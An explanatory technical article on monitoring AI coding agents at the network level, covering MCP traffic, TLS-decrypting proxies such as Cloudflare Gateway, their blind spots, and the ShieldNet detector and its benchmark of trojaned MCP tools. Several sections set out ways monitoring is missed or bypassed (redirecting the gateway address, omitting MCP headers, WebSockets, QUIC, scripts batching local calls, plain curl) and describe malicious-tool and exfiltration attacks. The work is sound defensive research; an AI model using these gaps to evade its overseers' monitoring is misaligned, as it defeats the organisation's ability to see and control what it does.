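# Network-level monitoring of commands between language models and software agents

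## What passes between a language model and an agent, and where it can be observed

Network-level monitoring of AI agents means observing the traffic they send and receive at a proxy, gateway, firewall or passive sensor. An agent is software in which a language model, running in a loop, chooses actions that tools carry out. Common examples are coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on a developer's computer and read files, edit code and start programs with the developer's privileges. The model that chooses those actions usually runs on its provider's servers, so its commands have to travel to the developer's computer, and an organisation that controls some point on the route may be able to record or stop them. The main alternative is a device-level sensor, which is monitoring software installed on the machine where the agent runs.

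What either method can record depends on which messages exist, who sends them and which path they take.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. In the words of Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; a program around it does. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual agent into a model backend, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries prompts and results between them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) similarly counts software as an agent if it reaches a model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has its own tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines can meet these criteria, which matters for monitoring because such a script has no installer and does not appear in software inventories.

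*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first sends the model service a request that holds general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's question. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, description and arguments. The standard shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The service runs the model and streams back its output, which is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell tool, gives the command `cat README.md` and carries an identifier. Codex runs the command, then sends a new request containing both the call and the text of the file, linked by that identifier. The model then produces either another call or an answer, and a single question can lead to hundreds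 of these rounds.

Model-side traffic consists of the messages between the agent and the service that runs the model. Tool-side traffic is everything the agent exchanges with its tools and with remote services, plus any traffic those tools cause.

A captured model-side message now often contains less of the conversation than it used to. When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, every request repeated the conversation so far, so a single request captured late in a session was close to a full transcript, unless Codex had already compacted the earlier part to save space. Three months later, Yu and Nathan (2026) reported in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex had moved most of this traffic to a persistent connection. Under OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, a follow-up message contains only the new items, such as the output of the last command, and the identifier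 of the previous response. One connection can also carry up to 16 responses in progress at once, each labeled with its conversation. An observer who starts reading partway through therefore gets fragments and has to sort them by label. Even an observer who has removed the transport encryption can't read everything, because Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and a separately encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

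### The Model Context Protocol

Some tools, like the shell, come with the agent. Others reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. An MCP server is any program that offers tools through the protocol, and it may be a small process on the developer's own laptop. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

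MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a request as structured text with a method name, parameters and a number that the reply repeats. An agent uses the method `tools/list` to fetch a server's catalogue of tools and `tools/call` to run one of them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of its transports, a message has the same meaning however it is sent. The two standard ways of sending it differ greatly for a network observer.

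In the stdio transport, specified in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page, the agent starts the MCP server as a subprocess on the same machine. It writes each request as one line to the subprocess's standard input and reads each reply as one line from its standard output. Programs on the same computer commonly use these channels to exchange text, and nothing sent through them crosses the network.

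The other transport, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page, treats the MCP server as an independent web service with a single address. Every message from the agent is its own HTTP request to that address. A shortened request to open a ticket would look like this:

```
POST /tickets/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example.com
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer ...
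Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_ticket

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_ticket",
            "arguments": {"title": "Checkout test fails",
                          "body": "..."}}}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name from the body. The July 2026 revision of the standard made this compulsory so that gateways and load balancers can sort requests without parsing the body. The arguments, which are normally the sensitive part, appear only in the body unless the server's designers have marked specific ones to be copied into headers.

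An MCP server can use HTTP and still run on the laptop, in which case requests to it don't cross a network and a proxy elsewhere never receives them. The specification advises such local servers to accept connections only from the same machine. The standard also permits custom transports, which need not carry the headers.

### A worked example: the failed build

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why last night's build failed. The model runs on a provider's servers, and the agent has already fetched the tool catalogues. The model first sends the agent a shell command that reads the end of the build log. The log shows a failed test, so the model sends a query for a local MCP server, which looks up past builds in a file on the developer's laptop and finds when the test last passed. Finally, the model sends a call for the agent to open a ticket through a remote MCP server.

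| No. | From and to | Content | Traffic | Crosses the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent to model service | Instructions, tool list, the developer's question | Model-side | Yes |
| 2 | Model service to agent | Tool call: shell, `tail -n 200 build.log` | Model-side | Yes |
| 3 | Agent to shell | The command | Tool-side | No |
| 4 | Shell to agent | 200 lines of the log | Tool-side | No |
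| 5 | Agent to model service | The same 200 lines | Model-side | Yes |
| 6 | Model service to agent | Tool call: look up earlier builds | Model-side | Yes |
| 7 | Agent to local MCP server | `tools/call` over stdio | Tool-side | No |
| 8 | Local MCP server to agent | The build history | Tool-side | No |
| 9 | Agent to model service | The same build history | Model-side | Yes |
| 10 | Model service to agent | Tool call: open a ticket | Model-side | Yes |
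| 11 | Agent to remote MCP server | `tools/call` over HTTP | Tool-side | Yes |
| 12 | Remote MCP server to agent | The ticket number | Tool-side | Yes |
| 13 | Agent to model service | The ticket number | Model-side | Yes |
| 14 | Model service to agent | The answer for the developer | Model-side | Yes |

Ten of the fourteen messages cross the network, and eight of those ten go to or from the model service. Each of the four messages that stay on the laptop has a counterpart among those eight. A shell command runs locally, but its text arrives from the remote model in model-side traffic, and its output usually goes back the same way. The same holds for the query over stdio. Someone who can read the model-side traffic can therefore read the text of commands that the agent issues locally.

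Model-side traffic records the commands the model issued and the results the agent reported, which can differ from what happened. Codex may need the user's permission before it runs a command, and the user may refuse. Both the model and an observer of this traffic see a command's effects only through the result that the agent program returns. The text of a command can also be a poor guide to its effects. If the model issues `make test`, the traffic contains that command and the printed output, but it doesn't record the programs that the makefile started, the files they changed or the connections they opened.

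Canale and Soulis note that local runtimes such as Ollama and LM Studio serve a model on the same computer as the agent, so traffic between the two never leaves that computer. In the build example, only the ticket request and its reply would then cross the network.

Even those two may take a path that the organisation does not control. Anthropic's answers to common questions about MCP explain that Claude Code connects to remote MCP servers directly from the user's computer. Remote connectors added through the settings of Claude Desktop connect from Anthropic's cloud instead, even though the application runs on the user's machine. OpenAI's *MCP connections* page describes the same arrangement as the default for the Agents API, and developers have to choose another setting to connect from the agent's own environment. When the provider makes the connection, the ticket request passes between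 two outside companies, and a sensor on the developer's network cannot record it. If the organisation hosts the ticket service itself, it will see a request arrive from Anthropic's addresses. Anthropic does not forward the user's address or identity, so the service can identify the user only if they have logged in to it.

Providers also run some tools entirely on their own machines. At Anthropic, these include web search and code execution. The model may run several searches or programs in succession before the agent receives a reply listing what ran and what came back. An organisation reading its model-side traffic can learn of these operations, but usually only after they have finished, when it is too late to prevent them.

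### What TLS hides

An observer on the open network normally cannot read the messages, although the example has so far assumed otherwise. Agents and model services protect their connections with TLS, the encryption used for ordinary secure web pages. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current TLS 1.3 standard, describes an initial handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. After that, the data is "only visible to the endpoints", and nobody can alter it in transit without detection.

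Because of TLS, a sensor between the laptop and the internet cannot read the developer's question, the `tail` command, the log or the ticket in the build example. It also cannot read the HTTP headers, including those in which MCP repeats the method and tool name. Those headers save a gateway the work of parsing the body, but only if the gateway already has the decrypted request. The sensor can still see traffic metadata, such as addresses, packet sizes and timing. Rescorla states that TLS does not hide the length of the data.

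The endpoints in that definition are the two programs that hold the keys, and monitoring tools read the content at one end or the other. A decrypting proxy acts as an endpoint itself. It accepts the agent's connection, reads the content and opens a second connection to the destination. Software on the laptop can read the text before the agent encrypts it, and the model provider reads it after decryption because the model needs it to answer.

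### The vantage points

A hook inside the agent program can run after the model has selected a tool and before the agent carries out the call. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* (Gerstenhaber and Johnson) describes this as the earliest place to intervene. The hook has the tool's name and arguments in plain form and covers local stdio servers, so it could check all three calls in the build example. But a security team has to reproduce its rules in every agent that employees use, and an employee can switch to another agent or disable the hook.

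The device's operating system is one layer lower. It handles every process the agent starts, every file it opens and every connection it makes. Monitoring software can record these events, and on Linux it often does so through a kernel facility called eBPF. The record shows which programs `make test` actually ran, but not why the agent ran them. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same to such a monitor as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

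A sensor on the network path, whether a firewall, proxy or passive tap, covers many machines at once and needs no cooperation from the agents. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, whose employer sells such a proxy, say a proxy gives the broadest view of remote MCP connections, provided that the traffic passes through it and that it can decrypt the traffic. A proxy cannot see the MCP messages in a local stdio call (messages 7 and 8 in the table), but if it decrypts the model-side traffic, it can read the command in message 6 and the result in message 9. Gerstenhaber and Johnson's claim that proxies cannot see local stdio calls is therefore too strong.

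An LLM gateway is a server through which an organisation sends its requests to model services. It does not need to intercept traffic, because the agent addresses the gateway as if it were the model service. Codex lets users configure that address, and Canale and Soulis observe that a single environment variable is enough for most agents. The gateway then handles all eight model-side messages of the build example in readable form. It does not handle the ticket request itself, which goes directly to the ticket service, and an agent can bypass the gateway entirely if the variable is set to another address, which is just as easy to do.

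Monitoring at the remote tool server covers only the requests sent to that server, but in detail. The ticket service authenticates the caller and checks the arguments before it acts on a request, and it can still refuse after those checks. Cloudflare's internal MCP servers use a control named WriteGuard, which allows reads, adds an audit record to permitted writes and blocks critical actions before they run. Employees cannot bypass it by switching agents. But the ticket service receives no information about the log or the build history except what the agent wrote in the ticket.

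The remaining vantage point is the model provider, which receives the model-side traffic of all its customers in plain text. Providers inspect this traffic. Yu and Nathan mention safety classifiers that process new input on each request, and Anthropic lists among the telemetry it collects all parameters of MCP tool calls and the servers' responses. An organisation that wants to use this vantage point depends on what the provider keeps and agrees to share. The provider knows what happened on the laptop only from the results that the agent sends back.

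### Where a monitor sits and what it reads

Whether a monitor is network-level or device-level is a separate question from whether it collects network data or data about files and processes. AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, runs on the same machine as the agent but reads the traffic between the agent and the model. It attaches to the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving data, and copies the unencrypted text there. Agent Detector, a Windows program by Canale and Soulis, also runs on the device, and much of its evidence is about which process is connected to which model service. An LLM gateway may run in a data centre far from any developer, yet its logs can contain many shell commands that ran on laptops.

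A monitor's position determines which machines and routes it covers, who can switch it off, and which events it can link. AgentSight, which runs on the device, can link a model's reply to the process the agent started a moment later. A network sensor cannot tell which process opened a connection, but it will pick up traffic from a laptop that has no monitoring software installed.

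## How Cloudflare's gateway recognises tool calls in decrypted traffic

An organisation that wants to read tool calls on the network has to decrypt TLS traffic, usually with a proxy. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells such a proxy, called Gateway, which filters the web traffic of a customer's employees. In August 2026 Cloudflare added a feature that identifies MCP requests in the traffic Gateway decrypts.

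### How a decrypting proxy reads the content

A server that uses TLS has to present a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A program accepts the certificate if it trusts the authority that signed it. Administrators who want to decrypt traffic add their own authority by installing its root certificate on every company device. The proxy can then sign a certificate for any website, and programs that rely on the device's list of authorities will accept it.

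Under the procedure in Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, the ticket request from the build example would travel like this:

1. Cloudflare's client software on the laptop sends the agent's traffic to a Cloudflare data centre.
2. The agent starts a TLS connection to `tracker.example.com`. Its opening message normally contains that name in readable form, and Gateway uses the name to decide which rules apply, including any rule against decrypting.
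3. Gateway completes the handshake in place of the ticket service, using a certificate it has signed for that name. The agent now shares encryption keys with Gateway.
4. Gateway opens a second TLS connection to the real ticket service and checks that service's certificate.
5. The agent sends its request. Gateway decrypts it, applies its rules to the plain text, encrypts it again for the second connection and forwards it. The reply comes back the same way.

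The traffic is encrypted on both sides of Gateway, so between the laptop and the ticket service its content is readable only inside Gateway, in the memory of Cloudflare's servers. If the customer turns decryption off, Gateway can filter HTTPS traffic by user, device, address and server name, according to Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)*, but it can't read the full URL, the headers or the body.

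A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic and does not relay it. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring products, argues for monitoring traffic between systems inside a company. ExtraHop's *The Anthropic MCP Flaw is a Wake-Up Call* (2026) claims that firewalls and device-level sensors miss exchanges between agents and internal MCP servers, and that customers who monitor at the protocol level can "see exactly what commands AI agents send and receive". However, ExtraHop's instructions start with decrypting the traffic. A passive sensor is not an endpoint of the connection, so it has to get the keys from one of the two programs that are. TLS 1.3 normally creates new keys for each connection, so a copy of the server's long-term key is not enough.

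A passive sensor can cover traffic between two internal servers, which may never reach a proxy at the company's internet boundary. Because it works from a copy of the traffic, it can raise an alarm but can't block a request. ExtraHop offers no measurements to support its claim, and network sensors can miss the flaw behind the post. Researchers at OX Security had reported that MCP runs local commands before checking whether they are legitimate, and a network sensor can detect a command on a developer's laptop only if the command causes traffic.

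### Why web addresses are a poor guide

Once a proxy has decrypted the traffic, it still has to tell MCP requests apart from other web requests. A Cloudflare tutorial shows administrators how to search up to 30 days of Gateway logs for hostnames containing `mcp` and for common paths such as `/mcp` and `/sse`. The ticket request would match because its path is `/tickets/mcp`. But the standard lets operators choose any address, so the search would miss the ticket service if it moved its MCP server to `/tickets/api`. Gerstenhaber and Johnson report that such ordinary addresses are not uncommon, and that they have also found unrelated services with `mcp` in their names.

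The tutorial adds a search of the request body for phrases such as `"method": "tools/call"`. This works at any address, but the scanner reads only the first 1,024 bytes of the body. JSON does not fix the order of fields, so a client that writes long arguments before the method name could push the phrase past that limit.

### The protocol header

The new detector checks each request that Gateway decrypts for `MCP-Protocol-Version`, a header that gives the version of the protocol the client is using. If the header is present, Gateway sets `experimental.is_mcp` to true. Administrators can see this value in their logs and use it in rules that allow or block requests, without having to maintain a list of addresses.

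How much the headers reveal depends on the version of MCP that the client uses:

| MCP version | What a proxy finds in the headers |
|---|---|
| Before 2025-06-18 | No version header |
| 2025-06-18 to 2025-11-25 | The version, on every request after the opening handshake |
| 2026-07-28 | The version and the method on every request, and the tool's name on every tool call |

The 2026 revision removed the opening handshake, so a proxy can recognise even the first request to an unknown server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, reports that in most of the cases it had seen, nobody wrote rules for individual tools when gateways still had to parse the request body to tell tools apart.

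The Model Context Protocol specification requires the `Mcp-Method` header on all requests. It also requires `Mcp-Name`, which contains the tool's name or the resource's address, when the client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt. If a name includes characters that HTTP headers can't safely carry, the client encodes it in Base64 between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. A monitoring rule that compares names has to decode any encoded names first, or it will fail to match a tool with, say, a Chinese name.

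A client could try to get past a proxy by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. To prevent this, a server that processes the body must compare the two and reject any mismatch with an HTTP 400 error. Servers running older versions don't make this comparison, so the specification advises proxies that enforce rules on these headers to check the version first and reject requests whose version is too old or that have no version header. An attacker who controls both the client and the server can still skip the comparison, so when an unknown server may be malicious, the proxy has to read the body itself.

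Gateway's detector used little of this information when it launched. A true value for `experimental.is_mcp` identifies a request as MCP traffic but doesn't distinguish a request for the tool catalogue from a call that deletes a database. Gerstenhaber and Johnson list control over specific tools among the features still to come. Cloudflare's *Changelog* labels the selector a beta and mentions that the detector uses "payload characteristics" as well as headers, but doesn't specify those characteristics. Cloudflare gives no error rate in either place. False alarms are probably rare, because unrelated software has little reason to send a header with this name. Missed requests are the greater concern, because any client that omits the header goes undetected unless the payload checks catch it.

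### What each field shows

Here is a fuller version of the ticket request, as Gateway would have it after decryption:

```
POST /tickets/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ...
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_ticket
Mcp-Param-Project: checkout

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
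 "params": {
   "name": "create_ticket",
   "arguments": {"project": "checkout",
                 "title": "Checkout test fails",
                 "body": "..."},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "1.0.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

| Field | What an observer learns |
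|---|---|
| `Host` and path | Which service receives the request. This alone does not establish that the request is MCP. |
| `Authorization` | The credential itself, which anyone who copies it may be able to reuse |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | That this is MCP, and whether the server has to check the other headers against the body |
| `Mcp-Method` | That the agent is calling a tool and not, for example, listing the tools available |
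| `Mcp-Name` | Which tool it is calling |
| `Mcp-Param-Project` | One argument, copied here because the server's designers marked it for copying |
| `id` | Which reply belongs to this request |
| `arguments` | What data the agent is sending and what it wants done |
| `clientInfo` | The name the agent program gives itself, which it could falsify |

The request does not contain the developer's question, the model's reasoning or the name of the process that sent it. Gateway can add the user and the device, because it can identify the company laptop that made the connection. The reply carries the tool's result and the same `id` as the request, so a proxy that logs the request and the reply can match each tool call to its result.

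### Unapproved servers and approved servers reached directly

Gerstenhaber and Johnson compare the network with the two other places where a company could control such a request. They are fairly frank about the limits of network control, although Cloudflare sells it.

| Control point | What it can do with the ticket request | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Refuse the server, ask the user to confirm, or remove data before anything leaves the laptop | Each agent program needs its own copy of the rules |
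| Network proxy | Link the request to a user and device, scan it, and block it on the way | It handles only traffic that passes through it, and reads only what it decrypts |
| MCP server | Check whether this caller may use this tool, test the arguments, limit the rate, or refuse | It protects only servers whose operators build in the checks |

Of the three, the proxy is the best placed to find servers unknown to the security team. Gerstenhaber and Johnson call the use of such servers shadow MCP. An employee can find a server in a code repository or a colleague's message and add it to an agent with one line of configuration, without the security team knowing which tools it offers or what data employees send to it. If the traffic passes through Gateway and Gateway decrypts it, the proxy can show the destination and the user, and can block the connection.

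An employee may also connect directly to a server that the company has approved. Cloudflare offers a portal, a single address that stands in front of a company's approved servers and applies its access rules, its selection of permitted tools and its audit log. An employee who enters the server's own address skips all of these. Gateway marks traffic that comes from the portal, so an administrator can block the rest:

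```
experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")
```

This rule stops the bypass only on connections that go through Gateway, so an employee using a home computer could still reach the ticket service directly. To prevent this, the service has to refuse requests that did not come through the portal, for instance by accepting connections only from the portal's addresses. In August the portal could reach only servers on the public internet, which left out many internal systems. Cloudflare has since announced in its *Changelog* that the portal supports MCP servers on private networks.

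### What the detector misses

Gerstenhaber and Johnson name several gaps in Gateway's coverage. Gateway receives no traffic from local stdio servers, from devices off the company's managed network, or from any other connection that bypasses it. It also receives none from connectors that run in a model provider's cloud. If an administrator has exempted a destination from inspection, Gateway relays the traffic without decrypting it and can't look for the header.

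Older clients leave another gap, which will shrink as people update their software. When the new revision came out on 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across Claude products. Cloudflare's development kit tries the new protocol first and falls back to the old handshake if the server doesn't support it. Custom transports and programs that ignore the standard may never send the header. Gerstenhaber and Johnson therefore consider the header strong evidence of MCP, but note that its absence doesn't rule MCP out.

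An agent can also do the same work without MCP. If the ticket service has an ordinary web API, the model can send the agent a shell command, such as `curl`, to open the ticket. Gateway would decrypt and log this request like any other, but `experimental.is_mcp` would be false and the MCP dashboard would not count it. The rule that blocks MCP traffic outside the portal would not block it.

### Connections that resist interception

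Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates or keys that their developers chose in advance. According to Cloudflare, most mobile apps do this. These programs reject the proxy's certificate even though the device trusts it, so the connection fails and the administrator has to exempt the program or do without it. The gateway no longer logs an exempted program's web requests or scans their content. If an agent pinned the certificate of its model service, the company could not both use the agent and read its model-side traffic by interception.

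Gateway cannot inspect mutual TLS connections, in which the client also proves its identity with a certificate, because it does not hold the client's private key and so cannot present that certificate to the server. Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension, hides the server's name in the opening message, and Gateway needs that name to choose a rule.

HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over QUIC, a transport protocol that uses UDP. Earlier versions run over TCP, the only protocol Gateway's proxy handles by default. Cloudflare's *HTTP/3 inspection* warns that HTTP/3 traffic bypasses inspection unless the administrator also turns on the UDP proxy. With both the UDP proxy and decryption on, Chrome drops HTTP/3 and retries over HTTP/2, while Gateway decrypts HTTP/3 directly for Firefox, Edge and command-line programs such as cURL. An agent that drives a web browser will behave as that browser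 does. Whether Gateway can inspect QUIC traffic therefore depends mostly on how it is configured.

WebSocket connections may be a more serious obstacle to monitoring coding agents. A WebSocket starts as an ordinary web request and then becomes a lasting two-way channel. A version of Cloudflare's *WebSocket traffic* from around the start of 2025 states that Gateway records only the opening request and some session details, and does not inspect or log what passes through the channel. If that is still true, Gateway cannot read most of Codex's model-side traffic, which moved to WebSockets in 2026. A guide from Netskope, another proxy vendor, shows Microsoft's Copilot also switching its chat to WebSocket. Forcepoint's *Auto-Tunnelling for WebSocket Traffic Enabled by Default* describes a setting that tunnels such connections under new policies, and tunnelling usually means relaying a connection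 without examining it. Administrators can block the switch to a WebSocket, but some applications may then stop working.

### Actions split over several requests

A proxy that decrypts everything can still miss an attack if it judges each request separately. ExtraHop gives the example of an attacker who prompts an agent to read a sensitive file, summarise it and send the summary to an outside site that poses as an error log. Each step resembles routine work. Iqbal (2025), in *Security Event Framework for AI Systems*, explains that ordinary scanners struggle with this because they look for known patterns or fragments of known documents. A 2 KB summary of a 500 KB report may contain the same secrets without matching any of them. An agent may also gather harmless-looking records over several days and then combine them.

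Iqbal works for Zscaler, a proxy vendor, and wrote the document as an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body. Its evidence is 28 minutes of proxy logs from one company. Cursor, an AI code editor, accounted for 57 of the 525 sessions. Five uploads within about five seconds sent 56 KB, apparently source code, to Cursor's servers, and the company's data loss scanner raised no alert. The logs are a useful example of model-side traffic passing unnoticed, but they are weak evidence about scanners in general, because a scanner set to look for card numbers, for example, would correctly have let source code through.

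Iqbal also says the sessions can be identified without decryption, with over 95% accuracy. But the signals include full URL paths and the user-agent header, which HTTPS encrypts, so the proxy must have decrypted the sessions to log these details. The accuracy figure also comes from the same small sample that supplied the signals.

To detect a sequence of actions, a monitor has to link requests to each other. The 2026 revision of MCP made this harder in one respect by removing the session identifier that servers could assign and clients repeated on each request. A proxy can still group requests by user, device and time. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also documents how clients can include trace identifiers in the `_meta` part of the body, which would let an observer link related requests from clients that send them.

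### When a proxy can see local tool calls

Gerstenhaber and Johnson's claim that proxies cannot see local stdio calls holds for their own detector. The model-side messages that carry the order and the result (messages 6 and 9 in the build example) have no MCP header, so the dashboard records nothing for the local lookup. A proxy that decrypts this traffic can still read both messages if it looks for them.

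A model's tool call is harder to find in decrypted traffic than an MCP request. The model service writes tool calls in its own format, so a search for `"method": "tools/call"` will not match. The call also arrives in the service's reply, so a scanner limited to request bodies, like the one in Cloudflare's tutorial, would miss it there. Cloudflare's *HTTP policies* cover both requests and replies unless an administrator narrows them. Many services stream a reply in small pieces, which the proxy may have to join before it can search for a tool call. An LLM gateway avoids the interception because the agent sends its requests to it openly, but it must still interpret the same formats.

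The order may also be a poor record of the calls that followed. Suppose the developer asks which tests have failed most often this year. The model could request one lookup after another, and each would appear in the model-side traffic. It could also write a script and tell the agent to run it:

```
for build_id in read_lines("builds.txt"):
    record = history.call("lookup_build", id=build_id)
    if record["status"] == "failed":
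        tally(record["failed_test"])
print_top(10)
```

If `builds.txt` lists 2,000 builds, the script makes 2,000 calls to the local MCP server. The proxy receives the code and, later, ten lines of output. An observer can tell that the script looked up builds, but not which ones or what the records contained, because the list and the replies stayed on the laptop. The observer learns even less if the script loads other code already on the machine.

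The proxy also cannot read tool calls when the model runs on the laptop or when the company has exempted the model service from decryption. It misses anything a local tool does but leaves out of its reply, although that activity may cause its own network traffic, which the ShieldNet detector examines.

### What decryption costs

Gateway has to decrypt many other requests to find the MCP ones. Unless the company exempts them, these can include an employee's visits to a bank or a doctor's website. Traffic between an agent and its model is also sensitive because it can contain whole source files, logs, customer records and whatever the developer typed. Iqbal advises companies that intercept TLS to notify users and obtain their consent, and to record metadata but not the content of conversations. A company that doesn't record content will have trouble investigating a harmful tool call, because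 most of the evidence is in the call's arguments.

How much a breach would expose depends largely on what the monitor keeps. Cloudflare says that it decrypts traffic only in memory and stores nothing on disk except content eligible for caching, which it encrypts. Customers can choose the region where decryption takes place. Cloudflare's statement does not cover the logs that customers keep. ExtraHop recommends capturing full packets so that analysts can reconstruct an agent's interactions from end to end. This would help after an incident, but it would also create an archive of prompts, files and credentials that an attacker would want to steal.

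For employees' own devices, Cloudflare suggests sending only traffic for the company's addresses and domains through Gateway. This protects personal browsing, but it also lets an agent on such a device reach public model services and unapproved MCP servers without passing through the proxy.

The proxy becomes a valuable target because an attacker who controls it can read the traffic and collect the access tokens in the `Authorization` headers. If an attacker steals the private key for the company's root certificate and can intercept a device's traffic, they can impersonate almost any website to that device.

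Programs on the device also cannot check the real server's certificate, since they receive only Gateway's, so they depend on Gateway to check it. By default, Gateway shows an error page when a server's certificate is untrusted. Administrators can instead choose "Pass through", which connects without a warning. This keeps badly configured internal services working, but a user or agent may then unknowingly send data to an impostor.

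The encryption can also differ between the two sides of the proxy. Gateway accepts connections from devices over TLS 1.1, which the internet's standards body retired in 2021. Current programs normally negotiate TLS 1.3, so this matters mainly for old software.

A 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Use TLS inspection* says organisations that mostly filter by hostname may not need to inspect most of their TLS traffic. An organisation that follows this advice can still block known MCP servers by hostname, but it can't use the new detector on the connections it leaves encrypted.

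## How ShieldNet detects harmful tools from network traffic

A proxy that reads tool calls records what the agent asked a tool to do and what the tool sent back, but not what else the tool's code may have done. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned its customers about an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`, which an impostor had published on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server. The agent could still ask the tool to send an email and receive a normal confirmation.

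ShieldNet, released in April 2026, looks for harmful tools by examining all the network traffic around a tool call, including connections that the tool doesn't report to the agent. Malicious code can leave a tool's description, inputs and outputs unchanged, but it must send packets to steal data or probe other machines.

### From packets to a verdict

A proxy on the user's machine decrypts web requests, and a packet capture also records traffic in other protocols. An event extractor then turns the packets into a list of events in time order, including the decrypted content of web requests. A language model processes the list and labels it with the name of an attack technique or the word "benign". The model is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run quickly, and the developers trained it for this task on about 6,000 samples.

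In one of the developers' examples, a user asks an agent for the local time in India in order to schedule a call. The recorded events include these:

| Event | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:58:45 | The agent sends the question to the model service, with two time tools on offer |
| 2 | 22:58:45 | The model calls `get_current_time` |
| 3 onwards | | Dozens of SNMP requests and replies pass between two machines on the internal network |
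| 101–102 | | One of these machines pings the other and gets a reply |
| 124 | 22:59:01 | The agent returns the time to the model |
| 125 | 22:59:02 | The model answers the user |

A clock tool copied a device's configuration over SNMP while it looked up the time. SNMP is a protocol for managing network equipment, and a clock tool has no reason to use it. ShieldNet correctly identified the attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same trace but judged it benign, and its explanation discussed only the conversation.

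ShieldNet's proxy runs on the same device as the agent, although the developers describe ShieldNet as a network-level system and its data come from the network. A proxy at a company's internet boundary would probably not have received the SNMP packets, because they stayed inside the internal network. ShieldNet can also record the traffic of a local tool that the agent calls over stdio. However, an organisation has to install it on every machine it wants to cover, and the proxy still has the usual problems with pinned certificates and QUIC.

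ShieldNet can also check a tool's traffic while the tool is running. In a demonstration with Claude Code connected to malicious MCP servers, the classifier ran on the latest 100 events after every 50 new packets. It could interrupt a long configuration dump partway through, but a tool that uploads one small file could finish before the next check.

### How the developers built the test

To measure detection, the developers created a benchmark called SC-Inject-Bench. They gave the code of real MCP servers to Cursor Agent, a coding agent, which found suitable places to insert malicious scripts. The scripts implement 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some scan for other computers, some hide data in domain name lookups, and others upload files to cloud storage. Cursor Agent left each tool's interface and normal behaviour intact.

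The developers then ran the tools through an agent, using prompts that a language model wrote to suit each tool's purpose. They kept a malicious case only if the agent called the tool and the captured traffic contained a marker from the inserted script. The test set covers 109 servers and 984 tools, and the developers ran each detector on 19,937 combinations of server, tool and technique.

Some detectors crashed or timed out on part of the set. Ramparts, a scanner that checks tools before they run, failed on 9.6% of the cases. The developers limited the main comparison to cases where every detector returned an answer.

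### The results, and what F1 conceals

One of the baselines reveals how the test set is composed. SafeNID, an existing intrusion detector, flagged every harmless tool, yet it scored an F1 of 0.974. If *m* is the share of malicious cases, *r* the share of them that a detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

F1 = 2*rm* / (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*) + *m*).

A detector that flags everything has *r* = *f* = 1, so its F1 is 2*m* / (1 + *m*). An F1 of 0.974 gives *m* = 0.949, so about 95% of the test cases are malicious. The published totals fit this figure if each of the 984 tools appears once in its harmless form, since 984 is 4.9% of 19,937.

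The last column below shows the share of malicious tools that each detector caught, calculated with the same formula. The other figures are the developers' results.

| Detector | What it examines | False positive rate | F1 | Malicious tools caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | The tool before it runs | 0.068 | 0.164 | 9% |
| Cisco AI | The tool before it runs | 0.009 | 0.029 | 1% |
| Ramparts | The tool before it runs | 0.124 | 0.172 | 9% |
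| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 0.022 | 0.051 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 0.013 | 0.027 | 1% |
| Suricata | Traffic | 0.000 | 0.062 | 3% |
| SafeNID | Traffic | 1.000 | 0.974 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Traffic | 0.344 | 0.908 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Traffic | 0.267 | 0.838 | 73% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained for the task | Traffic | 0.942 | 0.884 | 83% |
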